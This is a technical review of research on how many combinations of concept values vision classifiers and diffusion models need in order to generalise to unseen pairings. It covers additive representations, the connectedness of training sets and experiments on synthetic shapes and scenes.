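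A pair of narrow separate networks beat a widened shared network with eight times as many neurons, so size does not explain the advantage of separate networks. Madan and colleagues suggest that a shared network has to keep information about both concepts in the same features, while a separate one can discard whatever is irrelevant to its task.

The researchers scored each neuron in the last convolutional layer for specialisation. A neuron scores highly for category if it responds much more to one category than to the rest (selectivity) and responds about equally to that category from every viewpoint (invariance). The score is √(selectivity × invariance). Like accuracy, typical scores rose as training covered more combinations and were higher in separate networks. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not alter the neurons to test whether specialisation causes the better accuracy.

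Camposampiero and colleagues found the same advantage in newer experiments, where an answer counted only if every label was right. On MPI3D, a shared ResNet-18 got 41.6% of unseen combinations right and separate networks got 70.8%. On I-RAVEN, a dataset of abstract figures, the scores were 11.3% and 76.1%. Separate networks need several times as many parameters, so the researchers also tried separating only the first layer and the output layers. This increased the parameter count by at most 16% and raised accuracy to 54.0% on MPI3D and 66.2% on I-RAVEN.

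Other networks trained on the same images could therefore probably reach higher accuracies than Uselis and colleagues report. Training a separate network for each concept would not help in the volume test at k = 1, because each network would still have the same images and targets. At higher k, though, part of the gap that seems to come from having too few combinations may come from making one network learn both concepts.

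## How few combinations suffice when representations add up

Even a single shared network can keep two concepts apart if each contributes its own part to the features. In an *additive representation*, the vector for a combination is the sum of one vector per concept value:

f(red, cube) = u(red) + u(cube)

When representations add up, an image's features are a sum with one term for each concept, such as color or shape. Changing red to blue then shifts the features by the same amount in the same direction, whatever the shape. A model that has learned this shift from spheres could apply it to cubes.

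In their 2025 paper, Uselis and colleagues used two measures of this structure. The first compares the features f(x) of each image x with the sum s(x) of the vectors for its values:

R² = 1 − Σ‖f(x) − s(x)‖² / Σ‖f(x) − f̄‖²

Here f̄ is the average of the features over all images. R² is 1 if the features add up exactly. If every cell of an n-by-n grid had a random vector, R² would be about 2/(n + 1), or 0.18 for n = 10, so the same R² is stronger evidence of additivity on a larger grid.

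The second measure is the average cosine between the vectors of one concept and those of the other, which is 0 if the two sets are at right angles. The formula keeps the sign of each cosine, so positive and negative ones can cancel. For example, if each concept has two values and their vectors are centred on zero, the average is 0 whatever the angle between the two concepts.

Features can encode both concepts without being additive. Suppose a network with two features places a red cube at (0, 0), a blue cube at (2, 0), a red sphere at (0, 2) and a blue sphere at (2, 0.5). A straight line through (0, 1) and (2, 0.25) separates the spheres from the cubes. But a classifier that has never seen a blue sphere will tend to put the line at a height of 1, halfway between the red sphere and the cubes, and so misclassify the blue sphere as a cube. In an additive representation, the blue sphere would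 be at (2, 2), on the correct side. An additive fit to these four points still has an R² of 0.92, so a high R² doesn't rule out such mistakes.

### Three phases as coverage rises

Uselis and colleagues used 100 images of every combination, seen and unseen, to apply these measures to the networks they had trained from scratch. They also trained new linear classifiers on features from all the combinations to find out whether the features contained the concepts at all.

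At coverages up to 10%, these classifiers were less than 80% accurate, so the features lacked some of the information. Between 25% and 75%, the classifiers were 100% accurate, but the features had only begun to become additive. Above 75%, where the networks did best on unseen combinations, R² exceeded 0.8 and the average cosine fell below 0.1 or 0.2 (the paper gives both thresholds).

The lowest phase is largely the confounded case again. On a grid with ten or fourteen values on each side, coverage of 10% or less means each value is paired with just one partner. Only PUG, with 60 values, allows more than one partner per value at such low coverage.

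Additivity and accuracy both rise with coverage, so the correlation between them doesn't show that additive features cause the better accuracy. To show that, an experiment would have to make the features more additive while keeping the training combinations the same.

### Two partners per value

If the features are already additive, far fewer combinations are enough. Uselis and colleagues proved that with two partners per value (k = 2), the training data determine a linear classifier that labels all n(n − 2) unseen combinations correctly. They also assumed that the vectors are independent enough that no change of shape can look like a change of colour.

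Their proof uses the wrap-around pattern, which for n = 3 gives six training combinations:

| | cube | sphere | cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | seen | seen | unseen |
| blue | unseen | seen | seen |
| green | seen | unseen | seen |

Averaging the features of all the training images of each combination evens out the effect of other properties such as position. Subtracting the average over the whole training set then leaves, for each combination, the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. The training set average is the same as it would be over the full grid, because every value appears equally often in training.

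Each seen combination now supplies one equation, such as red sphere = u(red) + u(sphere). Three of them are enough to predict the red cone:

red sphere − blue sphere + blue cone
= [u(red) + u(sphere)] − [u(blue) + u(sphere)] + [u(blue) + u(cone)]
= u(red) + u(cone)

If we number the colours and shapes from 1 to 3, the red cone is cell (1,3), which equals (1,2) − (2,2) + (2,3). If one feature is 5 for red spheres, 3 for blue spheres and 8 for blue cones, it must be 5 − 3 + 8 = 10 for red cones. The values for the blue cube and the green sphere can be calculated the same way.

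A second way to estimate the red cone's features is red cube − green cube + green cone. If the two estimates differ, the features aren't additive, and a researcher can discover this without any pictures of a red cone.

The last step is to build the classifier. It splits a new image's features into a colour part and a shape part, then finds the closest colour vector and the closest shape vector. The split is unique because of the assumption that a change in shape can't change the features in the same way as a change in colour.

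One step of the published proof is wrong, although the result still holds. Uselis and colleagues write 2n equations for the 2n unknown vectors and say the system has full rank, meaning that no equation follows from the others. But in the example, the equations for red cube, blue sphere and green cone add up to the same total as those for red sphere, blue cone and green cube, because each total contains every colour and every shape once. So any one of the six equations follows from the other five, and the rank is 2n − 1. The equations therefore don't determine the individual vectors, since adding a vector t to every colour and subtracting it from every shape doesn't change any of the sums.

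The proof can be repaired with a lemma from the same appendix, which shows that the centred colour vectors sum to zero, and so do the shape vectors. Adding t to all n colour vectors would change their sum by nt, so t must be zero. The flaw in the proof does not affect the predictions for unseen combinations, because t cancels out of u(red) + u(cone).

### Why the arrangement matters

Two partners per value are not enough in every arrangement. Consider this alternative to the toy dataset of four colours and four shapes, again with counts of training images:

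| | cube | sphere | cone | cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 96 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| blue | 96 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| green | 0 | 0 | 96 | 96 |
| yellow | 0 | 0 | 96 | 96 |

This dataset has the same coverage, partners per value, samples per combination and concept frequency as the original toy dataset. But no training image combines a colour from the top left block with a shape from the bottom right one, or the reverse. We can therefore add any vector t to red, blue, cone and cylinder, and subtract it from green, yellow, cube and sphere, without changing the vector of any training combination. The colour vectors still sum to zero, as do the shape vectors, but the red cone moves by 2t. So the training data are compatible with any position for the red cone, or for any of the other seven unseen combinations.

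The training set must be *connected*. If each colour and each shape is a dot, and each training combination is a line joining its colour to its shape, then the set is connected when the lines lead from every dot to every other dot. The path red–sphere–blue–cone corresponds to the calculation for the red cone above. The wrap-around pattern with k = 2 is connected because it forms a single ring, whereas the two blocks form two separate rings.

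Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) proved in *Compositional Risk Minimization* that, for a related kind of model, the training data determine every combination of values within a connected group. They also proved that a model can match the training data perfectly and still be wrong about combinations that cross from one group to another.

So two partners per value are enough in the pattern that Uselis and colleagues used, but often not when the pairs are random. If we give each of ten colours a different shape at random, then do so again without repeating any pair, only about 27% of the resulting training sets are connected. A third round raises this to more than 99%.

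### The minimum number of combinations

A connected training set on an n-by-n grid needs at least 2n − 1 combinations. If each row and column is a dot and each combination is a line between two dots, the 2n dots start out as separate groups. Each line can merge at most two groups, so it takes at least 2n − 1 lines to join all the dots into one group.

One full row and one full column reach this minimum, for example every shape in red and a cube in every colour. Any other combination can then be computed from three of these, as in blue cone = blue cube − red cube + red cone. This takes 7 of the 16 combinations for n = 4, 19 of 100 for n = 10, and 119 of 3,600 for n = 60. Blue appears with only one shape, so each value does not need two partners either.

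The argument extends to more concepts. Take one combination as a base, such as a small red cube. The unknowns are the vector for the base and the change that each other value makes to it. If concept i has n_i values, it adds n_i − 1 changes. Each training combination supplies one equation, so the minimum is

1 + (n₁ − 1) + (n₂ − 1) + ...

One base combination, plus one more for each way of changing a single concept in it, is enough. Uselis and colleagues give the same count in their 2026 paper for concepts with equal numbers of values. For six concepts with ten values each, that is 55 of the million possible combinations.

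With three or more concepts, connectedness no longer guarantees success, even with the minimum number of combinations. A training set could consist of a large red cube, a large red sphere, a small blue cube and a small blue sphere. Four is the minimum for three concepts with two values each, and shared values link all four objects. But every red object is large and every blue object is small, so a model can't separate the effects of colour and size.

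More combinations are needed if they are chosen at random. For six concepts with ten values each, a formula from Mahajan and colleagues gives about 1,860 random draws for at least a 90% chance of determining the whole grid. That is far more than the 55 needed when the combinations are planned, but still under 0.2% of all combinations. For a ten-by-ten grid, the same formula gives more than 1,000 draws from only 100 cells, so it is useful only for much larger grids.

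### When the answer exists but training misses it

All these counts assume that the features already add up. In the experiments with networks trained from scratch, this happened only above about 75% coverage. On a ten-by-ten grid, that means about 75 combinations instead of 19, which leaves only about 25 unseen ones to predict. The small counts matter most when the features come from a model already trained on other images and the new data are only needed to train a classifier on those features.

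If the features are only roughly additive, shorter paths are better because each combination in the calculation adds error. The L-shaped layout never needs more than three combinations, while a ring of ten colours and ten shapes can need nine.

Even with exactly additive features, ordinary training may not find the right classifier. Suppose the red cube is at (0, 0), the blue cube at (4, 0) and the red sphere at (−3, 1). The blue sphere is then at (1, 1), by addition. The second coordinate alone would separate the shapes. But a classifier trained on the first three points, with its boundary halfway between the red cube and the red sphere, relies mostly on the first coordinate and labels the blue sphere a cube.

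This mistake is possible because the change of shape, (−3, 1), is not at right angles to the change of colour, (4, 0). Uselis and colleagues (2026) prove that under standard training, reliable generalisation requires features that are additive and at right angles across concepts.

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied a similar problem in models with fixed features and a trained linear output. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many values they share. The output for a pair seen in training then has the form

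g₁(first value) + g₂(second value) + g₁₂(pair)

The last term lets the model memorise any training set. It is absent for unseen pairs, so the output for those pairs is a plain sum. Additivity therefore follows from the theory rather than being assumed, but it holds only for outputs, and only on unseen pairs.

The difficulty is that gradient descent spreads the answer over all three terms, and whatever ends up in the last one is lost on unseen pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *memorisation leak*. In their main example, a model learns to add two numbers from −4 to 4, shown as symbols, after training on every pair that includes a zero. That is the L-shaped layout, with 17 of 81 pairs, and if the answers are sums it determines all the others. Yet on unseen pairs the model gives only a fraction m of the correct sum:

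m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

The training set has p full rows and p full columns. S measures how strongly the features represent single values as opposed to pairs, and it is 0.5 if they represent only single values. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 0.67 and the model's answer to 3 + 3 is 4. With p = 3 (45 pairs), m rises to 0.86 and the answer to 5.1.

This is one explanation of why networks benefit from more combinations than the minimum. Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same pattern in networks that learned their own features, including convolutional networks trained on pairs of handwritten digits, and ResNets and vision transformers trained on pairs of small photographs. The networks' predictions for unseen pairs were too small in magnitude by a roughly constant factor, and training on more rows and columns brought them closer to the correct sums.

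In another task, a context symbol indicated which of two other symbols decided the answer. When the training set lacked the largest block of combinations, the context alone predicted two-thirds of the training answers, and the deep networks scored below chance on the missing block. When a smaller block was missing, they scored above chance. A correct rule was available in both cases, but the stronger correlation between context and answer in the first case led the networks to use the context as a shortcut.

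### Additivity outside the features

Mahajan and colleagues don't require the features to add up. They assume additive *energies*, where an energy is a score for how badly an image fits a value. The probability of an image x of a red cone is

p(x | red, cone) = exp(−E(x, red) − E(x, cone)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The earlier calculation for the red cone still works, with log-probabilities in place of features and an extra constant. Their method trains a classifier of this form and then calculates the constants for unseen combinations from the training images.

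They tested it on Waterbirds, which contains images of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. They removed one of the four combinations from training at a time, leaving the minimum of three, and measured test accuracy on the worst of the four. Ordinary training averaged 43.0%, while their method averaged 78.7%, compared with 86.0% when no combination was missing. When they skipped calculating the new constants, their method's accuracy was only 55.7%.

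On NICO++, with 60 classes and six contexts, the improvement was smaller, from 35.3% to 40.3%, with a standard error of 4.3 points on the second figure. Both methods started from a pretrained ResNet-50. The Waterbirds result shows that ordinary training can do badly even with a connected training set and 75% coverage, and that a method built to use the additive structure can recover much of the loss.

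For image generators, Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, replace addition with any known rule for putting the parts of a picture together, such as one object covering another. They prove that a model generalises if it uses the correct rule and fits the training images perfectly. The training set must also include every setting of each part, with enough of the part visible across the images. (There are some technical conditions as well, such as smoothness.)

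The experiments used pictures of two simple shapes, each with its own position, form, size and colour. In training, at least one of the two was always at or near a fixed setting, a continuous version of the L-shaped layout. An ordinary network's score, the share of variance it reproduced, was 0.95 on new pictures of the kind it had trained on and −0.50 over the whole range of pictures. A negative score is worse than always producing the average picture. A network with a separate part for each shape and a built-in rule for overlap scored 0.96 and 0.95. The ordinary network did well when its training pictures came from the whole range, so it had enough capacity for the task. The conditions are sufficient for generalisation but not necessary, since another version of the model generalised despite violating the visibility condition.

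*Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (Aragam, Lyu and Yang, 2026) presents a theory that doesn't require knowing the rule in advance. In it, an unknown nonlinear function turns d hidden numbers into an output. The numbers follow a bell curve around zero in a base dataset, and each further dataset shifts the average of one of them. The model can learn to generate outputs for about 2^d combinations of shifts from a number of datasets proportional to d. With d = 10, the base and ten shifted datasets would cover 1,024 combinations. With d = 2, the averages in training are (0, 0), (a, 0) and (0, a), and the unseen combination is (a, a), which is the same L-shaped layout as before.

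The addition now takes place among the hidden numbers, and the images can depend on those numbers in complicated ways. But the learner must be given the source dataset of each example, and the function that maps hidden numbers to images may stretch or shrink distances only by a limited factor. The function must also have exactly as many outputs as hidden numbers. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels requires 12,288 outputs, so the theory does not directly apply to pictures that a handful of concepts can describe.

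## Diffusion models trained on simple shapes with a fixed number of images

Diffusion models generate images rather than label them, so they may need more or fewer combinations than classifiers do. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled test in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. They used three concepts with two values each: shape (circle or triangle), color (red or blue) and size (large or small). The 5,000 training images covered four of the eight combinations: large red circles, and the three that differ from them in one concept (large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles). This is the L-shaped layout again, with the fewest combinations that could be enough if representations are additive.

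### The order in which combinations appear

The model learned the unseen combinations in order of their distance from the training set. Until about the 10th pass through the data, it drew most things red, the majority colour in training. By about the 20th pass, it could draw small blue circles, which differ in one value from the nearest training combination. Small blue triangles differ in two, and the model learned to draw them rather suddenly at around the 40th pass.

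Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness by multiplication. A picture is right only if all three values are right, so a model that gets each value right 60% of the time, independently, gets the whole picture right 22% of the time. At 90% per value, the figure is 73%. They also give a simple formula for the time this takes. If a model has to learn n abilities, and has a probability p of learning each one at any step, the chance that it has learned them all after t steps is

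P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.05, a single ability has a 64% chance of having been learned after 20 steps and an 87% chance after 40. The chances of having learned all three are 26% and 66%. Part of the jump therefore comes from scoring the three together, and an average over the three values would have risen more smoothly.

A model that fails on unseen combinations may only need more training, so any comparison of datasets depends on when the models are tested. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained models on three kinds of circle and asked for the fourth, small and blue. With ordinary requests, some of the five runs succeeded after about 8,000 training steps and others failed. But when the researchers exaggerated the colour value in the request, or adjusted the model's internal vectors, every run could draw small blue circles from about 6,000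 steps. Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, analysed a much simpler task mathematically and predicted that performance on unseen combinations could improve, get worse and improve again during training. They then observed this in a diffusion model.

Park and colleagues also left the colour out of the labels for some red triangles during training, much as a web caption may include "strawberry" but not "red". The models learned more slowly. When every red triangle lacked its colour label, the models produced a red triangle when asked for a blue one.

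The number of images also mattered, at least when it was very small. Okawa and colleagues varied the number of training images of one combination from 0 to 300. About ten images of large blue circles were enough for the model to start changing colours, but it needed a greater number of large red triangles to start changing shapes. The model needed more images to generate unseen combinations than seen ones.

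In another experiment, they replaced the small red circles with small blue triangles, so that every small object in training was a triangle. If representations were additive, the four training combinations would still be enough to calculate the effect of size, which equals small blue triangle − large red triangle − large blue circle + large red circle. But when asked for small circles, the model still drew small triangles. Further training with an extra combination either left the error in place or made the model forget combinations it had already learned.

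Okawa and colleagues compare their toy task to research on mice, which can suggest hypotheses about people but can't show whether they are true. They also didn't compare different levels of coverage with the same total number of images.

### Shapes, scoring and four kinds of test

Sethi and colleagues made that comparison with the Visual Generative Lab, a set of programs that render simple objects and score the images a model generates. The programs can vary the number of objects and their size, position, rotation, colour and shape. The researchers trained diffusion models from scratch, mostly a transformer with about 22 million parameters, and gave the models the requested values as numbers or labels instead of captions.

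The scoring programs match the shape to a template and the colour to a list, and they check that the position is within 2 pixels and the rotation within 5 degrees of the request. A blank picture fails every check. When the researchers tested the programs on correctly rendered pictures, every picture passed, so a bad score is unlikely to be due to a scoring error.

They sort the test requests into four categories. For size and position, the training radii run from 6 to 14 pixels and the horizontal positions stop 7 pixels to the right of the centre, which gives requests like these:

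| Category | Example request |
|---|---|
| A: seen combination | radius 10 at 7 pixels, if training included that pair |
| B: unseen pairing of seen values | radius 10 at 7 pixels, if training included each value but not the pair |
| C: one value out of range | radius 16 at 7 pixels, or radius 10 at 14 pixels |
| D: both values out of range | radius 16 at 14 pixels |

Only category B tests compositional generalisation. Shape and colour have no C or D, since every shape and colour appears in training.

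### Coverage against samples per combination

The main experiment uses four shapes (circle, square, triangle and diamond) and eight colours, which give 32 combinations. Sethi and colleagues trained models on 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images, spread evenly over 8, 16 or 24 combinations. The numbers below are images per combination.

| Total images | 8 combinations (25% coverage) | 16 combinations (50%) | 24 combinations (75%) |
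|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 625 | 313 | 208 |
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 625 | 417 |
| 15,000 | 1,875 | 938 | 625 |

Joint accuracy on unseen combinations rose as the training set covered more combinations, whatever the number of images. Adding more images of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy. With 10,000 images and 75% coverage, the models drew every unseen combination correctly.

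This is some of the cleanest evidence for diversity over scale, since the total number of images is fixed and the models are otherwise the same. But the left-hand column has the same flaw as the classifier tests at k = 1. Every colour has to appear in training, so with eight colours and eight combinations, each colour appears with only one shape and identifies it. (Shape doesn't identify colour, because each shape comes in two colours on average.) This may be why accuracy on shape, in particular, rose with coverage. Eight combinations are also too few to connect the grid, which takes at least 4 + 8 − 1 = 11, and more images of the same combinations would not fix either problem.

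The other two columns are a fairer test of scale, but by 75% coverage there was little or no room for improvement. At 50%, results varied a lot between runs. In a related set of models with 15,000 images, three runs on the same 16 combinations ranged from 68.8% to 100%, so three runs per setting could easily miss a modest benefit from more images.

The images of one combination are also nearly identical, differing only in noise and slight changes of colour and background. A model probably has little left to learn after 208 pictures of a red triangle, whereas the thousandth photograph of a red bus may still show a new angle or a new street. The experiment therefore shows that near-copies are a poor substitute for new combinations, but it is weaker evidence about varied photographs of the same combination.

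### How many partners each value needs

Sethi and colleagues then varied the size of the grid, training models on four or eight shapes and eight or sixteen colours at the same three coverages, always with about 15,000 images. They describe each setting by k, the average number of colours each shape appears in. Since the grids aren't always square, the table also gives the average number of shapes per colour.

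| Shapes × colours | Training combinations | Colours per shape (k) | Shapes per colour | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 38.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 42.0% |
| 4 × 16 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 59.1% |
| 4 × 8 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 89.6% |
| 8 × 8 | 32 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 8 × 16 | 32 | 4 | 2 | 100% |
| six other settings | 24 to 96 | 6 to 12 | 2 to 6 | 100% |

Accuracy was near 40% at k = 2, between 59% and 100% at k = 4, and 100% whenever k was 6 or more. The fourth column helps explain the wide spread at k = 4. The setting that scored 59.1% had four colours per shape but only one shape per colour, so colour again determined the shape.

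If a model needs a fixed number of partners, k, for each value, the number of combinations it needs grows much more slowly than the grid. An n-by-n grid would require kn combinations, whereas 75% coverage would require 0.75n².

| Values of each concept | All combinations | Needed at k = 6 | Needed at 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 48 | 48 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 600 | 7,500 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 750,000 |

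The two rules agree on an eight-by-eight grid and differ by a factor of 125 on the largest one. Liang, Liu and colleagues give a more general reason to expect slow growth in *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose*. With c concepts of n values each, a model that represents every combination separately needs about n^c examples, but one that represents each concept independently might need as few as cn.

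However, these twelve settings are too few to establish a threshold in k. The total number of training combinations predicts accuracy almost as well as k does. Sethi and colleagues report that the logarithm of k explains 62% of the variation in accuracy, the logarithm of the total 60%, and coverage 49%. Every setting with at least 24 training combinations reached 100%, so a threshold of 24 combinations fits the data as well as a threshold of six partners. The 24-combination threshold can't hold for large grids, where 24 combinations wouldn't include every value once. The only square grid tested is eight by eight, so the experiment doesn't show whether six partners are still enough at n = 100. Five of the twelve results also come from a single run each.

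The threshold probably also depends on the concepts and the arrangement. ResNet-50 still got a fifth of its FunnySprites labels wrong with 13 partners per value, while Okawa and colleagues' model learned every combination from the L-shaped layout, though with only two values per concept. The number of partners, k, is also an average. If the pairs are random and k is six on a grid with 1,000 values per side, about 15 values of each concept have only one partner, and two or three have none.

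The number of missing combinations seemed to matter more than which ones were missing. Sethi and colleagues drew five random sets of 16 combinations from the four-by-eight grid and trained one model on each. Four models scored 100% on the unseen combinations, and one scored 87.5%.

### Other pairs of concepts

The same researchers tested eight pairs of concepts at three coverages, with six runs each. The percentages below are accuracies for one concept of each pair on unseen pairings, not joint accuracies.

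| Pair | Concept scored | 25% coverage | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour and count | count | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
| size and position | size | 46.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| shape and position | shape | 12.9% | 54.6% | 100% |
| rotation and position | rotation | 5.6% | 73.8% | 100% |
| size and shape | size | 26.2% | 50.5% | 72.3% |
| colour and shape | shape | 93.2% | 98.0% | 100% |
| shape and count | shape | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

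The eighth pair, colour and position, was almost perfect throughout.

These gains are weaker evidence than the fixed-budget test that diversity helps. Every combination has the same number of images here, so a training set with more combinations is also larger, and its model trains for more steps. Going from 25% to 75% coverage can roughly triple the number of images and steps. The fixed-budget test suggests that the extra images contributed little to the gains for colour and shape, but there is no such test for pairs such as rotation and position.

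The coverage percentages are also only nominal, because the researchers added combinations until every value appeared. At "25%", the models for colour and shape trained on 11 of the 32 combinations, with about 3,400 images in total. Their accuracy was 93.2% on shape and 94.5% on colour, so they got both right at least 87.7% of the time. The models trained on eight combinations and 15,000 images got both right only 38.4% of the time. Three more combinations seem to have helped far more than 11,600 more images, and 11 is the smallest number that can connect this grid. The two sets of models differ in other ways, including how long they trained and how the researchers added noise, so this comparison is only suggestive.

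The pair of size and shape improved less than most other pairs, probably because the two aren't independent in the picture. A triangle and a circle with the same nominal radius have different areas. Two-thirds of the size errors at 75% coverage were triangles of radius 12 that the models drew about 8% too large.

Shape and count is the only pair for which neither concept improved with coverage. At 75% coverage, the models got the shape right in 10.0% of pictures and the count in 46.4%. In 79% of the pictures, neighbouring objects touched and merged into a blob that matched no shape. The objects stand in a row with small gaps, so a slight drawing error can make the shape score as wrong. The small gaps don't fully explain the failures, since the models drew the familiar combinations perfectly with the same gaps. However, the trend for this pair is weak evidence, because the grid has only 12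 combinations and three were left for the test at 75% coverage.

### New pairings and new values

A model that can pair known values in new ways may still fail on a value outside its training range. At 75% coverage, the models for size and position were almost perfect on unseen pairings. When the requested size was out of range, size accuracy fell to 21.8%, though the position was still always right. When the requested position was out of range, position accuracy was only 3.7%, and size accuracy fell to 8.9%, even for sizes within the range. The models for rotation and position had seen only four angles, and when asked for another, they drew nearly every arrow at the closest of those four.

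Sethi and colleagues tested whether more data would extend the range. They trained models for one concept at a time on 10,000 to 80,000 images, keeping the number of training steps nearly the same. The percentages are accuracies on out-of-range values.

| Concept | 10,000 images | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| size | 77.6% | 76.3% | 75.4% | 80.4% |
| position | 67.7% | 69.1% | 70.1% | 73.5% |
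| rotation | 81.2% | 79.3% | 87.8% | 64.2% |
| count | 14.6% | 17.5% | 16.3% | 13.3% |

None of the changes is larger than the variation between runs. The result for count is not very informative, because the standard model got only 54.7% of its training counts right in this setup. Changing the range of the training values did move the limit. A model trained on radii from 5 to 20 pixels could draw circles from 3 to 24, while one trained on 11 to 26 could draw them from 7 to at least 32. As with combinations, the model benefited from new kinds of examples rather than more of the same kind.

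Models can also fail on values inside the training range if the gap between training values is wide. Liang and colleagues trained a model on pictures of a horizontal and a vertical stripe, leaving out every picture in which either stripe lay in a band about six pixels wide. The model could combine positions but not fill in missing ones. When only the vertical stripe belonged in the missing band, the model placed the horizontal stripe correctly but the vertical one incorrectly. Sethi and colleagues' models did much better, with 96.8% accuracy on circles halfway between two training sizes, but those sizes were only one pixel apart. Copying the nearest training size would have scored about 70%.

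Whether a model can go beyond its training range also depends on its design. In a cleaner version of the counting task, the standard transformer averaged 52.5% on counts just outside the range, while a U-Net, an older kind of network, averaged 79.6%. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, likewise found that some but not all models could draw more objects than any training scene contained.

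Sethi and colleagues caution that their data are synthetic, that they mainly tested one architecture, and that the findings may not carry over to natural images. They tested eight released image generators only on single concepts, not on unseen pairings. Their own model also took numbers as input rather than the text prompts those generators use. When they replaced the numbers with sentences encoded by CLIP, the model still drew its training sizes perfectly, but its accuracy on the sizes in between fell from 96.8% to 13.3%. They did not repeat the fixed-budget experiment with sentences, so it is unclear whether six partners per value would be enough for a model that takes text prompts.

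## Diffusion models trained on scenes with several objects

Image generators are much better at drawing one object than several. On GenEval, a standard test that uses object detectors to check whether a picture matches its prompt, models such as Stable Diffusion 3 score above 80% on single-object tasks but often below 50% on tasks with several objects. For example, Stable Diffusion 3 can draw a red banana but fails on "six skateboards" and "black cup and yellow tv". In *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of this difference comes from the training data.

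A program collected captions with a number word from LAION-2B, and a language model kept those in which the number counted physical things, as in "two dogs" but not "USB 3.0". The more often a count occurred in the captions, the more accurately Stable Diffusion 3 tended to draw it. Phrases for position were also unevenly distributed, with "in front of" more than ten times as common as "left of" or "right of".

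The correlation doesn't show that rarity causes the errors, because large numbers are both rarer in captions and harder to draw. To separate the two, Jeong and colleagues built MOSAIC, a program that renders simple scenes for three tasks:

- *Colour attribution*: one sphere and one cube, each in one of ten colours.
- *Spatial relations*: a brown sphere, and a second sphere in one of ten directions from it.
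- *Counting*: one to ten identical spheres.

The objects appear at random positions without overlapping. The researchers trained U-Net and transformer diffusion models of about 90 million parameters from scratch. The models received labels instead of sentences, and separate classifiers checked 50 pictures for each request.

### Rare values and crowded scenes

The first experiments left no combinations out of the training data. They compared balanced training sets with skewed ones, in which the most common value had 7.5 times as many images as the rarest. Accuracy on colour attribution and spatial relations stayed above 90% with both kinds of set, at sizes from 2,000 to 100,000 images.

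In counting, by contrast, models trained on 2,000 images were nearly perfect, but only because they had memorised them. The models failed with 10,000 and 50,000 images, which were too many to memorise but too few to learn counting from, and recovered with 100,000. The best accuracy on a balanced set of that size was 96.2%. Skew made little difference to this pattern.

A model trained on a balanced set of 10,000 images, with 1,000 examples of each count, drew one sphere correctly every time but ten spheres only 44% of the time. So large counts are hard even when they aren't rare, which probably explains part of the correlation in LAION-2B. However, a 7.5-fold skew is mild compared with the skew in web data, so the experiment doesn't show that rarity is harmless there.

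The number of objects in a scene seems to matter more. When Jeong and colleagues raised it to as many as ten in the other two tasks, accuracy with 10,000 images also fell, though less than for counting. One reason may be that the number of possible arrangements grows so quickly as objects are added. If a picture had only 64 places for a sphere, there would be 64 ways to place one sphere, 2,016 ways to place two, and about 150 billion ways to place ten. A thousand pictures would show most of the arrangements of one sphere but almost none of the arrangements of ten.

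With 10,000 images, counting accuracy also peaked early in training and then declined. The models increasingly drew too few spheres, although the pictures stayed sharp and the training loss kept falling. The same happened with models of 40 million and 200 million parameters. Counting accuracy also fell when the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3 further on about 1,500 captioned pictures, although its accuracy on positions rose.

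*How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation. It shows that diffusion models need more data to learn large-scale structure than small-scale structure, so a model trained on a dataset of intermediate size produces pictures that are coherent locally but not as a whole. A picture of eight perfect spheres instead of ten fits that description, but the paper's theory is about a simplified grammar, not counting.

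### Pairs held out of a ten-by-ten grid

Testing new combinations requires two concepts. The colour attribution task already has two, the colour of the sphere and the colour of the cube. For the other tasks, Jeong and colleagues paired ten colours with the ten counts and, separately, with the ten directions. They removed whole diagonals from each grid of 100 pairs, in the same wrap-around pattern as in the classifier experiments, and kept the total number of images about the same. The last three columns give the number of images per combination.

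| Diagonals removed | Partners per value (k) | Coverage | 10,000 images | 50,000 images | 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 111 | 556 | 1,111 |
| 3 | 7 | 70% | 143 | 714 | 1,428 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 8 | 2 | 20% | 500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |

All of these training sets are connected. Even with eight diagonals removed, the remaining two form a single ring, so a model with additive representations could generalize to the 80 missing pairs.

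Accuracy on unseen pairs fell in all three tasks as the researchers removed more diagonals, least for colour attribution and most for spatial relations. The U-Net's accuracy dropped sharply once more than half of the pairs were missing, as the number of partners per value fell from five to two. In Sethi and colleagues' experiments with single shapes, accuracy was also low at two partners and much higher at four or more.

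The errors differed between tasks. With half of the pairs missing, the models confused similar colours, such as purple with red or blue, and their counts were usually off by one, but their errors in direction had no clear pattern. The models still placed spheres correctly in the directions that had appeared with each colour in training, so they had probably learned direction together with colour instead of separately.

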